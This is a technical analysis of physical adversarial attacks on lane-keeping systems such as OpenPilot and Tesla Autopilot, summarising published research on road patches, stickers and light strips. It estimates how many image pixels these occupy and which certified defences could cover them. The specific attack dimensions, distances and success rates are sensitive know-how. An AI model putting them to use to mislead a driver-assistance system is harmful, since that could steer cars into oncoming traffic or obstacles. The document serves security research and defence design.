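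Newer saloon cars seem to dive less. Young, Gish and Siegmund (2024), in *Front Bumper Dive During Maximum Braking of ABS-Equipped Vehicles*, braked twelve recent vehicles as hard as possible from about 65 km/h. The average maximum drop of the front bumper was 4.3 to 6.3 cm for the saloons and 7.8 to 9.1 cm for the minivans and crossovers. Young and colleagues measured only the front, but if the rear rose by the same amount, the pitch would have been 1.0 to 1.5° for the saloons and 1.9 to 2.2° for the larger vehicles.

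A pitch of 2.5° moves the horizon up about 40 pixels in the reference camera's crop, to 8 rows below the top edge. So even hard braking leaves the horizon in view in most cars, if the software has already corrected the camera's permanent tilt. Lane centring also rarely happens during a hard stop. OpenPilot limits its own braking, and the attack by Sato and colleagues assumes a car that drives at the speed limit with open road ahead. If pitch grows in proportion to deceleration, gentle braking at 0.2 g causes about half a degree of pitch, which moves the horizon about 8 pixels.

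No single correction for braking would suit every car. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VehDyn*, simulated emergency braking with five types of vehicle at four speeds, and peak pitch varied more between vehicles than between speeds. Acceleration pitches a car up rather than down. In Anderson and Anderson's tests, hard acceleration raised most front bumpers and lowered the rear ones by amounts that imply a pitch of 0.7 to 1.2°.

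Bumps cause faster changes. Jahoda and Čech (2025), in *Predicting Road Surface Anomalies by Visual Tracking of a Preceding Vehicle*, drove over speed bumps 6 centimetres high at about 20 km/h. If its springs and tyres do not compress, a car with axles 2.7 metres apart points up by 1.3° when only its front wheels are on such a bump, and down by the same angle when only its rear wheels are. The footprint moves by 20 pixels each way. The bumps' edges sloped at 7°, so the front wheels climbed them in less than a tenth of a second, and the image could shift by about 11 pixels between consecutive frames. The newer OpenPilot networks receive two frames at once, so a marking's footprints in those frames would be misaligned by more than the car's forward motion alone would cause.

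Much of the pitch that an inertial sensor records on hilly roads has no effect on the footprint, because the road tilts too. Chen and colleagues compared the car's pitch with its tilt relative to the road in recordings from real drives, using laser scans of the ground 5 to 15 metres ahead. On crests, the car's pitch changed by 2.30°, but the ground tilted by only 0.84° relative to the car. In dips, the figures were 1.49° and 0.32°. For the reference camera, the relative tilts amount to shifts of about 13 and 5 pixels. On one of their drives, the pitch changed by about 1.7° while the road's gradient fell from 2.9% to zero, which is also a change of 1.7°. The pitch changed by a further 2.6° when the driver braked.

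### What calibration corrects

The alignment step that prepares the image crop for OpenPilot's model removes only the fixed tilt from the camera's mounting. The remaining tilt changes as the car moves on its suspension.

Software can estimate the fixed part of the pitch from the video alone. When the car drives straight ahead, the scene appears to stream outwards from the point the car is moving towards. In a level camera's image, this point lies on the centre row. If the camera points down by θ, the point lies f · tan θ above the centre, so software can calculate the pitch from the point's row. On a flat, straight road, the lane lines converge at the same height. *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, a chapter of an online course, uses the lane lines to estimate pitch and yaw. In its simulation, a car with a perfectly calibrated camera stayed within about 5 centimetres of the middle of the lane.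 A car that had to estimate the angles drifted away from the middle at first, then returned once it had gathered enough data.

Single estimates are noisy, so practical systems combine many. OpenPilot's calibration program collects estimates in blocks and rejects those from slow driving and from turns, according to its own tests, which Qodo's *Testing Camera-Odometry Calibration Implementation in OpenPilot* reproduces. If the measured pitch moves beyond an allowed spread, the program starts again. This suits a device that has slipped on the windscreen, but it does not correct for the car's nose dipping each time it brakes to a stop.

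Car makers combine a workshop check with calibration on the road. Under the service procedure in Tesla's *Camera*, the mechanic sticks tape on a target at a height of 130 centimetres. In the camera image, the top edge of the tape must fall between the lines for +1 and −3 degrees. At the reference camera's focal length, this band would be 64 pixels high, a quarter of the height of the crop. The driver must then steer manually for up to 160 kilometres while the camera calibrates itself. NVIDIA, whose DriveWorks software also calibrates cameras during driving, calls it "unrealistic" to rely on factory calibration alone for holding a lane.

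Calibration of this kind is too slow to correct for braking. According to NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, estimating the camera's height takes less than 2 minutes 41 seconds in three quarters of cases and up to 4 minutes 15 seconds in the rest. A hard stop from 65 km/h takes about two and a half seconds.

Other methods update the angle continuously. *Online Extrinsic Camera Calibration for Temporally Consistent IPM Using Lane Boundary Observations* (Lee, Baik and colleagues, 2020) estimates pitch and yaw from the point where the lane lines meet, then finds the roll and height that give the lane its expected width. A filter carries the estimates from frame to frame. *Towards Accurate Ground Plane Normal Estimation from Ego-Motion* (2022) uses the camera's own movement. Its estimates followed the rocking of the car well in most frames and kept parallel lane lines parallel in the bird's-eye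 view, but they were less accurate in a sharp right turn.

Jahoda and Čech track fixed points in the scene between consecutive frames. They leave out points on other cars, which move independently. In one speed bump example, this tracking worked better than a phone's motion sensor, whose errors built up over time.

A defence could use such estimates to track where the road lies, or enlarge the protected region to allow for errors in pitch. However, a marking that creates a false lane line might also corrupt pitch estimates based on lane lines.

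## How many pixels does a dirty road patch occupy, near and far?

The longest patches in the main experiment by Sato and colleagues measured 5.4 by 36 metres. At 7 metres, a patch this size fills about 5% of the reference camera's full frame and 38% of the model crop. At 50 metres, it fills 0.07% of the frame and 0.55% of the crop. Every drive in that experiment began about 7 metres from the patch, so its high success rates come from frames where the patch filled a large part of the network's input.

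### The main experiment

Sato and colleagues added these patches to recorded video rather than laying them on a road. They chose 40 ten-second clips of human driving, half on highways and half on local roads, all with open road ahead. For each clip they made one patch to send the car left and another to send it right, giving 80 scenarios. They used a model of the car's motion to compute where OpenPilot's steering would have taken the car, and shifted and rotated each later frame to match.

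The patches were 24 to 36 metres long and 5.4 metres wide, which is one and a half times the width of a 3.6-metre highway lane and twice that of a 2.7-metre local lane. A patch centred in the lane therefore lies under both lane lines, so the design had to reproduce them.

An attack counted as successful if, within 2.5 seconds, the car moved 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road, compared with the same drive without a patch. These distances take a car as wide as a Toyota RAV4 from the middle of the lane to the lane line, so a successful attack makes the car touch the line but not necessarily leave the lane completely.

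The faintest patterns succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, and two versions that were easier to see succeeded in all of them. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. In that time, a car travels 26 metres at 105 km/h and 18 metres at 72 km/h. Since the car starts 7 metres before the patch, it typically touches the lane line 11 to 19 metres past the patch's near edge.

An earlier report on the same attack, *Security of Deep Learning based Lane Keeping System under Physical-World Adversarial Attack* (2020), used patches 3.6 metres wide and 36 metres long, which did not cover the lane lines. At 7 metres, a patch this wide would fill 28% of the crop. The car left its lane after 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, 1.0 seconds at 105 km/h and 1.3 seconds at 72 km/h, having travelled 26 to 32 metres. Three scenarios are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the attack can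 work with a patch narrower than 5.4 metres.

### The footprint from 50 metres to 7

All values in the table are calculated for the 36-metre patch with the area formula for a level camera on a flat road. They assume the reference camera and a patch centred in front of the car.

| Distance to the patch | Width at near edge, pixels | Width at far edge, pixels | Height, pixels | Area, pixels | Share of the full frame | Share of the model crop |
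|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 702 | 114 | 133 | 54,200 | 5.3% | 38% |
| 15 m | 328 | 96 | 52 | 11,100 | 1.1% | 8.4% |
| 30 m | 164 | 75 | 20 | 2,400 | 0.24% | 1.8% |
| 50 m | 98 | 57 | 9 | 720 | 0.07% | 0.55% |

The patch's footprint grows 75-fold between 50 and 7 metres, with most of the growth at the end. At 72 km/h, the patch gains about 1,700 pixels in the 20 frames the car takes to get from 50 to 30 metres, and 43,000 in the eight frames from 15 to 7 metres.

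Rounding to whole pixels matters much less for the patch than for the one-metre square. At 50 metres the patch touches about 830 pixels on average, 15% more than its area in the image. At 7 metres the difference is under 2%. For the near values, the uncertainty in camera height matters more than rounding, because each 10 centimetres of height changes the area by 8%.

### Why the two percentages differ

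The crop keeps the frame's original scale but has fewer pixels, so a patch that fits inside it fills a share of the crop 7.8 times as large as its share of the full frame.

At 7 metres the ratio is slightly lower, because the near end of the patch is 702 pixels wide and the crop is only 512. The patch fills the width of the crop from the patch's near edge to a point 9.6 metres ahead. The crop cuts off about 4,100 of the patch's 54,200 pixels, and the remaining 50,100 make up 38% of the network's input.

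A defence in front of the network has to deal with the larger percentage, which is the patch's share of the crop. Applying the defence to the full frame, before the software cuts out the crop, would not make the task easier, even though the patch covers only 5.3% of that frame. The network would still receive only the crop, and the attacker would still control the same 50,100 pixels of it.

The lost pixels are also the ones that matter most for finding the lane. On a highway, both lane lines run across the patch, so a mask that covers the whole patch hides them from 7 to 43 metres ahead. The crop still shows each line between 6.4 and 7 metres, and whatever is visible beyond 43 metres, in the 26 rows below the horizon. The network would have to produce nearly the same lane from these parts as it does from the whole image.

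### Longer patches work better, with almost the same footprint

Sato and colleagues also tested shorter patches. The next table lists their success rates and calculated footprints. The last column gives the number of frames in which any part of the patch appears in the crop, if the car starts 7 metres away and drives at 105 km/h.

| Patch length | Success rate | Area at 7 m, pixels | Share of the crop at 7 m | Frames with the patch in view |
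|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 48,100 | 34% | 10 |
| 18 m | 83% | 51,300 | 36% | 14 |
| 24 m | 91% | 52,800 | 37% | 18 |
| 36 m | 100% | 54,200 | 38% | 26 |

Tripling the patch's length from 12 to 36 metres adds only 13% to its footprint in the first frame, yet the success rate rises from 66% to 100%. Longer time in view probably explains much of the increase, because the attack needs many misleading frames in a row. At 105 km/h, a 12-metre patch leaves the crop after less than half a second. When the attack still succeeds, the car has presumably turned far enough by then to drift on to the line.

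The experiment does not isolate this effect, because a longer patch also covers more of the distant lane from the first frame on. But it shows that the number of pixels a patch occupies in a single frame is a poor guide to how dangerous the patch is.

A comparison with painted lines supports the same conclusion. Sato and colleagues replaced the patch with one straight white line, 10 centimetres wide, within the same area of road. They tried many positions and kept the most successful line for each scenario. Lines within a 12-metre area succeeded in 2.5% of scenarios, and lines within a 36-metre area in 54%. At 7 metres, the longer line covers only about 1,000 pixels, or 0.8% of the crop. A long enough marking can therefore mislead OpenPilot in about half of the scenarios with one-fiftieth of the patch's pixels.

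### Which distances matter

After the first frame, the patch's share of the crop grows to 49% when the car is 6 metres away and peaks at 58% when the near edge reaches the bottom of the crop, 5.3 metres ahead of the car. The share then falls slowly as the far edge approaches. After 0.9 seconds it is 52% at 105 km/h and 56% at 72 km/h. The car's sideways drift changes these figures by no more than about two percentage points.

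In an average successful attack, the 36-metre patch fills between 38 and 58% of the network's input in every frame. These near frames were enough to steer the car out of position. A guarantee limited to patches covering a few percent of the crop would not have applied to any of these frames.

No drive in the main experiment included distances of 15 or 30 metres, so the results don't show whether the patch would already have misled the network there. *Deployability Improvement, Stealthiness User Study, and Safety Impact Assessment on Real Vehicle*, a short 2021 follow-up paper by Sato, Shen and colleagues, states that the attack starts to take effect about one second before it succeeds, with the patch 7 metres away. That figure probably reflects where the simulated drives started more than any limit on the distance at which the patch works.

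Another reason to expect near frames to count for more is that lane-line errors close to the car should affect steering more than errors far away, as Sato and Chen (2022) point out in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*. They also found that the usual accuracy scores for lane detection, which weight near and far points equally, did not correlate significantly with how far an attacked car strayed from the lane centre.

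When the car started at 6 or 6.5 metres instead of 7, the success rate stayed almost the same. The car's sideways position mattered more. The attack succeeded in 98 to 100% of cases from the middle of the lane and in 88 to 94% from almost the edge.

The larger distances matter for a defence that relies on alerts. To give a driver 2.5 seconds before the car touches the lane line, an alert would have to come about 1.6 seconds before the car reaches the 7-metre mark. At 72 km/h, the patch is then 39 metres away and fills 1.0% of the crop. At 105 km/h, it is 54 metres away and fills 0.46%. The patch might therefore be small enough for a defence to handle while a warning would still help, but the defence would need to recognise a threat that may not yet have changed the detected lane.

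Drivers are unlikely to notice the danger by themselves. Sato and colleagues showed 100 survey participants images of the road from 3 seconds to 1 second before the attack succeeded. Even with the most visible pattern, fewer than 25% said they would take over by the last image, in which the patch was 7 metres away. The participants saw still images and did not know the study concerned attacks, so the survey is better evidence of how harmless the patch looks than of how drivers would react at the wheel.

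### The printed patch and the simulator

Two further tests used other distances. The following table gives calculated footprints for both, again for the reference camera.

| Test | Patch size | Distance to the patch | Area in the full frame, pixels | Share of the model crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch, scaled up from 1:12 | 4.8 by 12 m | 5 m | 88,600 | 50% |
| Printed patch, scaled up from 1:12 | 4.8 by 12 m | 9 m | 24,400 | 19% |
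| Simulator | 5.4 by 70 m | 50 m | 900 | 0.69% |
| Simulator | 5.4 by 70 m | 100 m | 180 | 0.14% |

The printed patch measured 40 centimetres by one metre and lay on the miniature road described earlier. It was the only dirty road patch in these tests that a real camera recorded. Sato and colleagues mounted an EON dashcam on a tripod and recorded the steering angle that OpenPilot output. The angle changed from 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch to 24.5 degrees to the left with it, close to the 23.4 degrees they had computed beforehand.

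At all 45 camera positions, the steering angle stayed between 23.2 and 26.1 degrees to the left. The patch filled about 50% of the crop at 5 metres and 19% at 9 metres, yet the steering error was practically the same. The effect must begin to fade at some size below 19% of the crop, but the test did not include smaller sizes.

Changing the light had little effect either. Under 12 lighting conditions, from a dim room to the equivalent of an overcast midday, the angle stayed between 20 and 25 degrees to the left. The camera's automatic exposure kept most of the images similarly bright, which helped the attack.

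For the simulator test, Sato and colleagues connected OpenPilot to LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator. They laid a 70-metre patch on a highway next to a concrete barrier and on a local road with a truck in the opposite lane. The car started 50 or 100 metres from the patch, at nine positions across the lane. It hit the barrier or the truck in every run. (The results list 100 runs for each road, although 18 starting positions with ten repeats each would make 180.)

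This test comes closest to showing what the patch does at a distance. In the averaged paths, the car first steered correctly towards the middle of its lane and veered left only later. This is consistent with the patch having little influence while it fills less than one percent of the crop. The distance at which that influence began cannot be determined from the paths or from the reported success times of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Both times are shorter than the car needs to cover the first 50 metres, so timing must have started closer to the patch.

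The extra length of the simulator's patch adds little to its footprint near the car. At 7 metres, the 70-metre patch fills 39% of the crop, compared with 38% for the 36-metre one. The extra length mainly keeps the patch in view for longer.

### No test with a printed patch and a moving car

Sato and colleagues also tested the attack on a real car, but without putting a patch on the road. They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove at about 45 km/h along a quiet dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. At a chosen moment, the software replaced the lane-detection network's output with false outputs recorded in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten normal ones.

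The Camry's safety systems did not prevent this. Its collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic brakes never engaged. These results show what happens after the network has produced a false lane, but not whether a camera in a moving car would capture a printed patch clearly enough to cause one.

The tripod test covered the steps from a printed patch to a steering decision, and the Camry test covered those from a false lane to a collision. No test covered the whole sequence from a printed patch on a real road to a car leaving its lane. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap. OpenPilot would not engage in the Camry below 45 km/h, and they had no access to a private test track where they could lay a full-size patch.

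The missing test could come out either way. Vibration, motion blur, dirt and imperfect placement could all weaken the patch. But in simulation, 95% of the attacks still succeeded when random shifts moved the car about a metre from its expected path on average.

### Later results and newer versions

The original experiments tested 2019 versions of OpenPilot, mostly 0.7.0, which was released that December. Patches made for two older versions, 0.6.6 and 0.5.9, succeeded in 90% and 100% of scenarios respectively. A patch made for one version worked against another in 63% of cases on average, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which version the victim uses. Sato and colleagues could not test closed systems such as Tesla's. By July 2021 they had informed 13 companies that develop lane centring, and ten had replied and begun to investigate.

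In their 2021 comparison of lane-detection networks, Sato and Chen applied the 5.4 by 36 metre patch, again starting at 7 metres, to four networks from other research groups, with OpenPilot 0.7.0 steering the car. The patch moved the car by more than 0.735 metres in either direction in 78 to 98% of 40 highway scenarios, and in the intended direction in 48 to 78%. The hardest network to mislead fits curves to the lane lines, as OpenPilot's does, and tends to predict straight lanes.

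These rates somewhat overstate the patch's effect, because the simulated car strayed just as far from the human driver's path in 5 to 30% of drives without the patch. The calculated crop percentages do not apply to this test, because Sato and Chen adjusted the size and field of view of the images to suit the other networks.

Evidence for newer OpenPilot versions is indirect. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes a test with version 0.9.5 on a Comma 3X, a successor to the EON. The experimenters moved the device along a miniature road, where light through two slits in a canopy cast two bright parallel strips. OpenPilot switched from following the real lane lines to following the strips, and it switched earlier when the strips were brighter. The newer network can therefore still mistake a pattern on the road for a lane, but the strips looked far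 more like lane lines than a stained repair does, so the result does not show that a dirty road patch would work.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* simulates the effect of a patch on version 0.9.7 of the system, without placing a patch in the camera's view. While the simulated car crossed the area where a patch would lie, the experimenters changed the network's predicted curvature by 3%, based on the results of Sato and colleagues. Without safety measures, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in every run. A simulated driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds prevented 48% of these accidents, and one who reacted after one second prevented 78%. The study assumes that the patch works whatever its size in the image, and measures how well drivers and safety systems cope with a successful attack.

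*Securing the Lane* (2025) tested patch attacks on four other lane-detection networks in simulation. Adding random noise to the images, or training the networks on attacked images, greatly reduced the attacks' success without lowering accuracy. Blurring worked less well. On OpenPilot, however, noise weak enough to leave normal driving unharmed did not stop the dirty road patch. The networks and attacks differ too much to tell which result is more typical, and none of these defences comes with a guarantee.

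Two papers from 2026 cover related risks, but neither repeats the patch experiment, so neither shows how a recent OpenPilot network responds to a dirty road patch. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* tests OpenPilot in simulated drives on roads with misleading visual features in the surroundings. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* cites the dirty road patch as evidence that patches on the road surface can make a lane-centring car leave its lane, and calls for tests on real hardware in which the car responds to its own errors.

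The main input in the newer versions has the same size and focal length as the crop used here, so the 36-metre patch still fills 38% of it at 7 metres. The newer versions also have a wide view with half the focal length, in which the same patch fills about 10%. When a network receives two consecutive frames, the patch appears slightly smaller in the older one. At 72 km/h, a patch 7 metres away in the newer frame was 8 metres away in the older one, where it fills 31% of the main view.

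## How many pixels do small stickers occupy, and when are they too small to register?

At 7 metres, a white sticker one centimetre wide and 1.5 metres long fills about 33 pixels of the reference camera's image, while the 36-metre dirty road patch fills about 1,600 times as many. At 15 metres the sticker fills only four pixels, but a Tesla that drove towards a sticker of this size from 15 metres away detected it as a lane line. Stickers have misled a Tesla in two published experiments, and neither gives a size below which they stop working.

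### The 2019 experiment

Keen Security Lab, the car-hacking team of the Chinese internet company Tencent, worked with a Tesla Model S 75 running Autopilot software version 2018.6.1. The car's main front camera delivered images of 1280 by 960 pixels. For each image, the lane network output a grid of 640 by 416 numbers that indicated where it had found lane lines. To match this grid to the camera image, the lab added 48 empty rows at the top and 16 at the bottom, then doubled the scale. Each number therefore corresponds to a block of two by two camera pixels. This limits how precisely the network can place a line, but it does not set a minimum size for the markings the network can react to, because the input still has the camera's full resolution.

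The lab first tried to make a real line disappear. Strong digital noise over the left lane line removed it from the output, while weaker noise barely changed the output. On a real road, patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but a driver would have noticed even the smallest arrangement the lab used. The lab suspects that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines. The size of a real line may also matter, because small patches leave most of it visible.

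Creating a false line took much less. Three tiny squares drawn into a camera image were enough for the network to output a lane line with high confidence. The lab then put a few small stickers on the road at an intersection, where the painted lines stop. With automatic steering on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of the line on its right. Halfway across, it identified the left line of the road ahead as its right line and drove into the oncoming lane. The report doesn't give the size of the stickers or the number of runs.

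In its reply, Tesla did not dispute what the car did, but said this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. That argument depends on the driver noticing the error in time to correct it. Tencent Keen Security Lab printed Tesla's statement with its announcement. But Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, praised the research as "solid work", The Register (2019) reported. In FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road*, Enrique Dans, a professor of information systems, compared the stickers to a booby trap and saw no bug in the software.

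### Lines one centimetre wide

Jing and colleagues, several of whom worked at the same lab, published the measurements that the 2019 report lacks. They used the same car model and 2018 software, so neither experiment shows how a current Tesla would respond.

Jing and colleagues described each marking by its length, width, angle, position relative to the camera and brightness relative to the road. For several markings, they also specified the number and spacing. After correcting for lens distortion, they used the pinhole formulas to draw the marking into a camera image. Because the measurements were in centimetres and degrees, the researchers could later lay a matching sticker on a real road.

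The researchers searched for effective markings in five camera images. In each image, the network detected no lane line on the side where they later added the marking. The table lists the best marking for each image. The last three columns are calculated for the reference camera because the paper does not give the Tesla camera's focal length.

| Scene | Width and length | Distance to near edge | Added brightness, scale of 0 to 255 | Width, pixels | Height, pixels | Area, pixels |
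|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, bright ground | 1 by 117 cm | 15.3 m | 12 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 3 |
| Clean, bright ground with other objects in view | 5 by 59 cm | 13.4 m | 28 | 3.4 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Clean, dark ground with other objects in view | 3 by 72 cm | 12.5 m | 12 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 10 |
| Underground garage | 1 by 133 cm | 11.7 m | 7 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 7 |
| Dirty, bright ground with other objects in view | 1 by 83 cm | 10.1 m | 25 | 0.9 | 8.3 | 7 |

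All five markings would cover less than 0.01% of the model crop. They were also faint. In the garage, the network detected a line after its pixels brightened by only 7 steps out of 255.

The markings are small partly because of how the search scored them. It ranked each marking by the strength of the false line in the network's output, divided by the total brightness the marking added to the camera image. This score favours small, faint markings that a driver would overlook, even if larger ones would produce a stronger line.

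In a separate test, Jing and colleagues gradually narrowed a marking that was 3 metres long, 20 centimetres wide and 16 metres ahead. The score roughly tripled at 1 centimetre, the smallest width they tried. But if the number of brightened pixels shrank in proportion to the width, the false line kept only about a sixth of its strength. Wider stickers therefore probably work better, though they are easier to see.

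The digital markings may also have been slightly easier to detect than real stickers of the same size. Jing and colleagues brightened every pixel on a marking by the same amount, but a real line thinner than a pixel covers only part of that pixel and so brightens it less.

### Stickers on a real road

The road test removes most of this doubt. Jing and colleagues laid white stickers to the left of the car, drove towards them from 15 metres away to 3 metres away, and recorded 60 frames of the network's output. They tested a single sticker measuring 1 centimetre by 1.5 metres, and a pair measuring 1 centimetre by 40 centimetres each, set 70 centimetres apart.

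The single sticker produced a false line over most of the approach, strongest between 12 and 5 metres. The pair worked best between 7 and 5 metres. Turning the stickers by 15 or 30 degrees weakened the effect, but darkness did not. At 7 metres or more, the pair produced a stronger false line in the dark than in bright light.

The next table gives the calculated footprint of the single sticker in the reference camera's image.

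| Distance to the sticker | Width, pixels | Height, pixels | Area, pixels | Share of the model crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 1.3 | 28 | 33 | 0.025% |
| 10 m | 0.9 | 14 | 12 | 0.009% |
| 12 m | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 0.006% |
| 15 m | 0.6 | 6.7 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 30 m | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.0004% |

In a final test, the car crossed an intersection with automatic steering on, at an average of just over 40 km/h. It followed the false line and ended up 5.1 metres to the left, in the oncoming lane. Jing and colleagues describe one run and give no success rate.

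They calculate that the swerve took 0.918 seconds, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds a driver needs to react, but this is unrealistically short. A car that starts out driving straight would need a sideways acceleration of at least 12 m/s² to move 5.1 metres in that time, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. The figure fits a car already travelling at 30 degrees to the road, so it seems to leave out the time needed to turn. At 3 m/s², still a fairly sharp swerve, the car would need at least 1.8 seconds. That would give a driver who reacts within 1.3 seconds time to start correcting partway through, but not one who needs 2.5 seconds.

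Jing and colleagues reported the attack to Tesla, which confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour. The company again pointed to the driver's duty to pay attention and mentioned no plan for a fix.

### What a single pixel can record

A pixel records the average light from the piece of road it covers, which is Z/f wide and about Z²/(f · h) long. The table below compares this piece with a 1 cm wide line and a 20 cm × 20 cm sticker, both straight ahead of the reference camera.

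| Distance | Width of road per pixel | Length of road per pixel | Width of the 1 cm line, pixels | Height of the square, pixels | Area of the square, pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 0.8 cm | 4.4 cm | 1.3 | 4.4 | 113 |
| 10 m | 1.1 cm | 9 cm | 0.9 | 2.2 | 39 |
| 15 m | 1.6 cm | 20 cm | 0.6 | 1.0 | 12 |
| 30 m | 3.3 cm | 81 cm | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

At 10 metres, the square covers 0.004% of the full frame and 0.03% of the model crop.

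Fine detail along the road disappears first. At 30 metres, each pixel covers a piece of road about 25 times as long as it is wide. Two small stickers with a 50-centimetre gap between them along the road can then merge into one spot, while two side by side with a gap of only 5 centimetres can still appear separate.

This helps explain why Jing and colleagues found long, narrow markings more effective than short, wide ones. Their single sticker is 150 times as long as it is wide on the road, but only about 16 times as tall as wide in the image at 10 metres. It still spans 14 rows there, enough to look like a line. The square sticker at 15 metres is 12 pixels wide and one pixel high, so it looks like a horizontal dash rather than a lane line.

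The pair of stickers may well have worked less well at a distance because each was so short. For the reference camera, each spans about three pixel rows at 12 metres, compared with ten for the single sticker. The sampling limit does not explain the result. The 70-centimetre gap between the two stickers is at least one pixel row high up to about 28 metres, so they would have been distinct throughout the test.

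### How far away a sticker can act

A sticker narrower than a pixel still brightens that pixel in proportion to the share it covers. Suppose a sticker forms a white line 1 centimetre wide, two metres to the left of the camera, and is 100 steps brighter than the road on the scale of 0 to 255. At 15 metres, the line covers at most 37% of any one pixel and so brightens it by up to 37 steps. At 30 metres, the increase is still as much as 18 steps, well above the 7 that sufficed in the garage image.

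Brightness alone therefore doesn't rule out a response at 30 metres, but the number of pixel rows is a more serious limit. At that distance, the 1.5-metre sticker spans fewer than two rows, so the network has very little from which to recognise a line. A sticker would have to be 4.9 metres long to span as many rows at 30 metres as the 1.17-metre marking did at 15.3 metres. These figures leave out camera blur and noise, which would shorten the range further.

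The shrinking test also gives a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades. When Jing and colleagues moved a 1 by 52 centimetre marking from 16 to 12.9 metres away, the score rose by half. The marking's area in the image grew by a factor of 1.9. If the number of brightened pixels grew at the same rate, the false line would have become nearly three times as strong. With so few pixels, rounding makes this estimate uncertain.

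The road test began at 15 metres, so it does not establish the maximum range. It used one car, one camera and stickers of one width. A camera with a longer focal length records more detail at every distance, and a longer or wider sticker remains recognisable from farther away.

A sticker that works only at short range can still be dangerous. At 40 km/h, a car gets from 30 to 12 metres away in 1.6 seconds, then crosses the stretch between 12 and 5 metres, where the single sticker worked best, in 0.6 seconds. At 105 km/h, that stretch takes only a quarter of a second. Such a brief false line might have little effect in an ordinary lane, but at an intersection it only has to start the swerve. In both Tesla experiments, after swerving, the car took a real line for the right edge of its lane and stayed on the wrong side of the road.

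The model crop would cut off part of this range. A sticker two metres to the side of the reference camera leaves the crop when it is 7.1 metres ahead. Tesla's network received the whole camera image, so it could respond to stickers that an OpenPilot-style crop would already have excluded.

### Later tests with larger markings

Sato and Chen later tested four other lane-detection networks by drawing a single line, much larger than the Tesla stickers, into road images. The share of lane-line points that the networks placed correctly fell by 4 to 29 percentage points, compared with 19 to 51 for a dirty road patch designed with full knowledge of each network. The line had the least effect on the network that fits curves, the type OpenPilot uses, but that network was also the least accurate without an attack.

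In *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, bright strips of light about 6 to 36 centimetres wide and more than 10 metres long consistently misled three newer networks. When contrast was poor, strips 8 or 12 centimetres wide often failed, but strips 15 or 20 centimetres wide still worked.

These widths are far above the single centimetre that was enough for the Tesla. The networks were different, and the strips all appeared on roads with real lane markings, whereas the Tesla images had no detected line on the side where the sticker went. When OpenPilot 0.9.5 drove in simulation, one strip never caused an accident or a lane departure, even when the software detected it as a line. The car soon returned to the real lane lines or the kerb. Only two parallel strips, which together looked like a complete lane, led it away.

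The same study tested a real Honda Civic steered by OpenPilot 0.9.5. Two strips, each 13.7 centimetres wide and 18.5 metres long, led the car into cardboard barriers. The marked lane was unusually narrow, at 1.6 metres, which is less than the car's width. At 7 metres, each strip would fill about 1,300 pixels of the model crop (1.0%), roughly 40 times as many as the sticker that the Tesla detected.

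Tracking lane lines over several frames stopped 58.5 to 68% of the false lines from the strips. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of those around it, stopped almost none. It might do better against a sticker one centimetre wide, because even a small median filter removes lines one pixel across. But it would also remove the far ends of real lane lines, which are just as thin in the image.

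## What patch sizes can certified defences cover?

For networks that label every pixel, researchers have computed certificates for patches of up to about 2% of the image for recovery and 5% for detection. On the reference camera's model crop, those are squares 51 and 81 pixels wide. Even for smaller patches, the guarantee leaves out more than a third of the pixels. Certified classifiers score higher, mostly with patches of 1 to 3% of the image, but they guarantee only a label for the whole image. There appears to be no published patch certificate for lane detection.

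### How Demasked Smoothing works

Yatsura and colleagues introduced Demasked Smoothing in 2022 as the first certified patch defence for semantic segmentation, the task of giving every pixel a label such as "road" or "sky". The defence works with any segmentation network without retraining.

The method makes several copies of an image and masks a different part of each. An inpainting network fills in the masked part with a guess based on what remains visible. The segmentation network then labels each completed copy, and the method compares the labels pixel by pixel. If a mask hides the whole patch, the patch cannot influence that copy, because the inpainting network never receives it.

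The filling-in step is essential because a segmentation network treats a black area as an object in the scene. When Yatsura and colleagues left the hidden areas black in a test on 200 images, the share of certified pixels fell from 63% to 21% for detection and from 47% to 19% for recovery.

For detection, each masked version of the image hides one column. The output is the network's ordinary segmentation of the unmasked image, and the masked versions are only used to check it.

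Recovery hides much more of the image. The method divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and assigns them in turn to five versions, so that each column is visible in exactly one version. Each pixel then gets the label that most versions give it.

A square patch covering 0.5% of the model crop is about 26 pixels wide. The crop would have 20 columns of that width, and each version would show four of them. If the car drives in the middle of a straight lane 3.6 metres wide, each lane line crosses about ten columns. Each version would therefore show only two short pieces of each line, and the inpainting network would have to predict the rest.

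### Why recovery needs 2T + 1 versions

Let K be the number of versions, and T the largest number in which a single patch can be even partly visible. Yatsura and colleagues prove that no patch can change a pixel's label if K is at least 2T + 1 and all K versions of the clean image agree on that label.

Suppose all K versions label a pixel "road", and an attacker then adds a patch. At least K − T versions hide the patch completely, so they are unchanged and still give "road". The attacker can change at most T votes, and since K − T is at least T + 1, "road" still wins. With only 2T versions, the attacker could force a tie, which the method settles by the order of the labels in a list.

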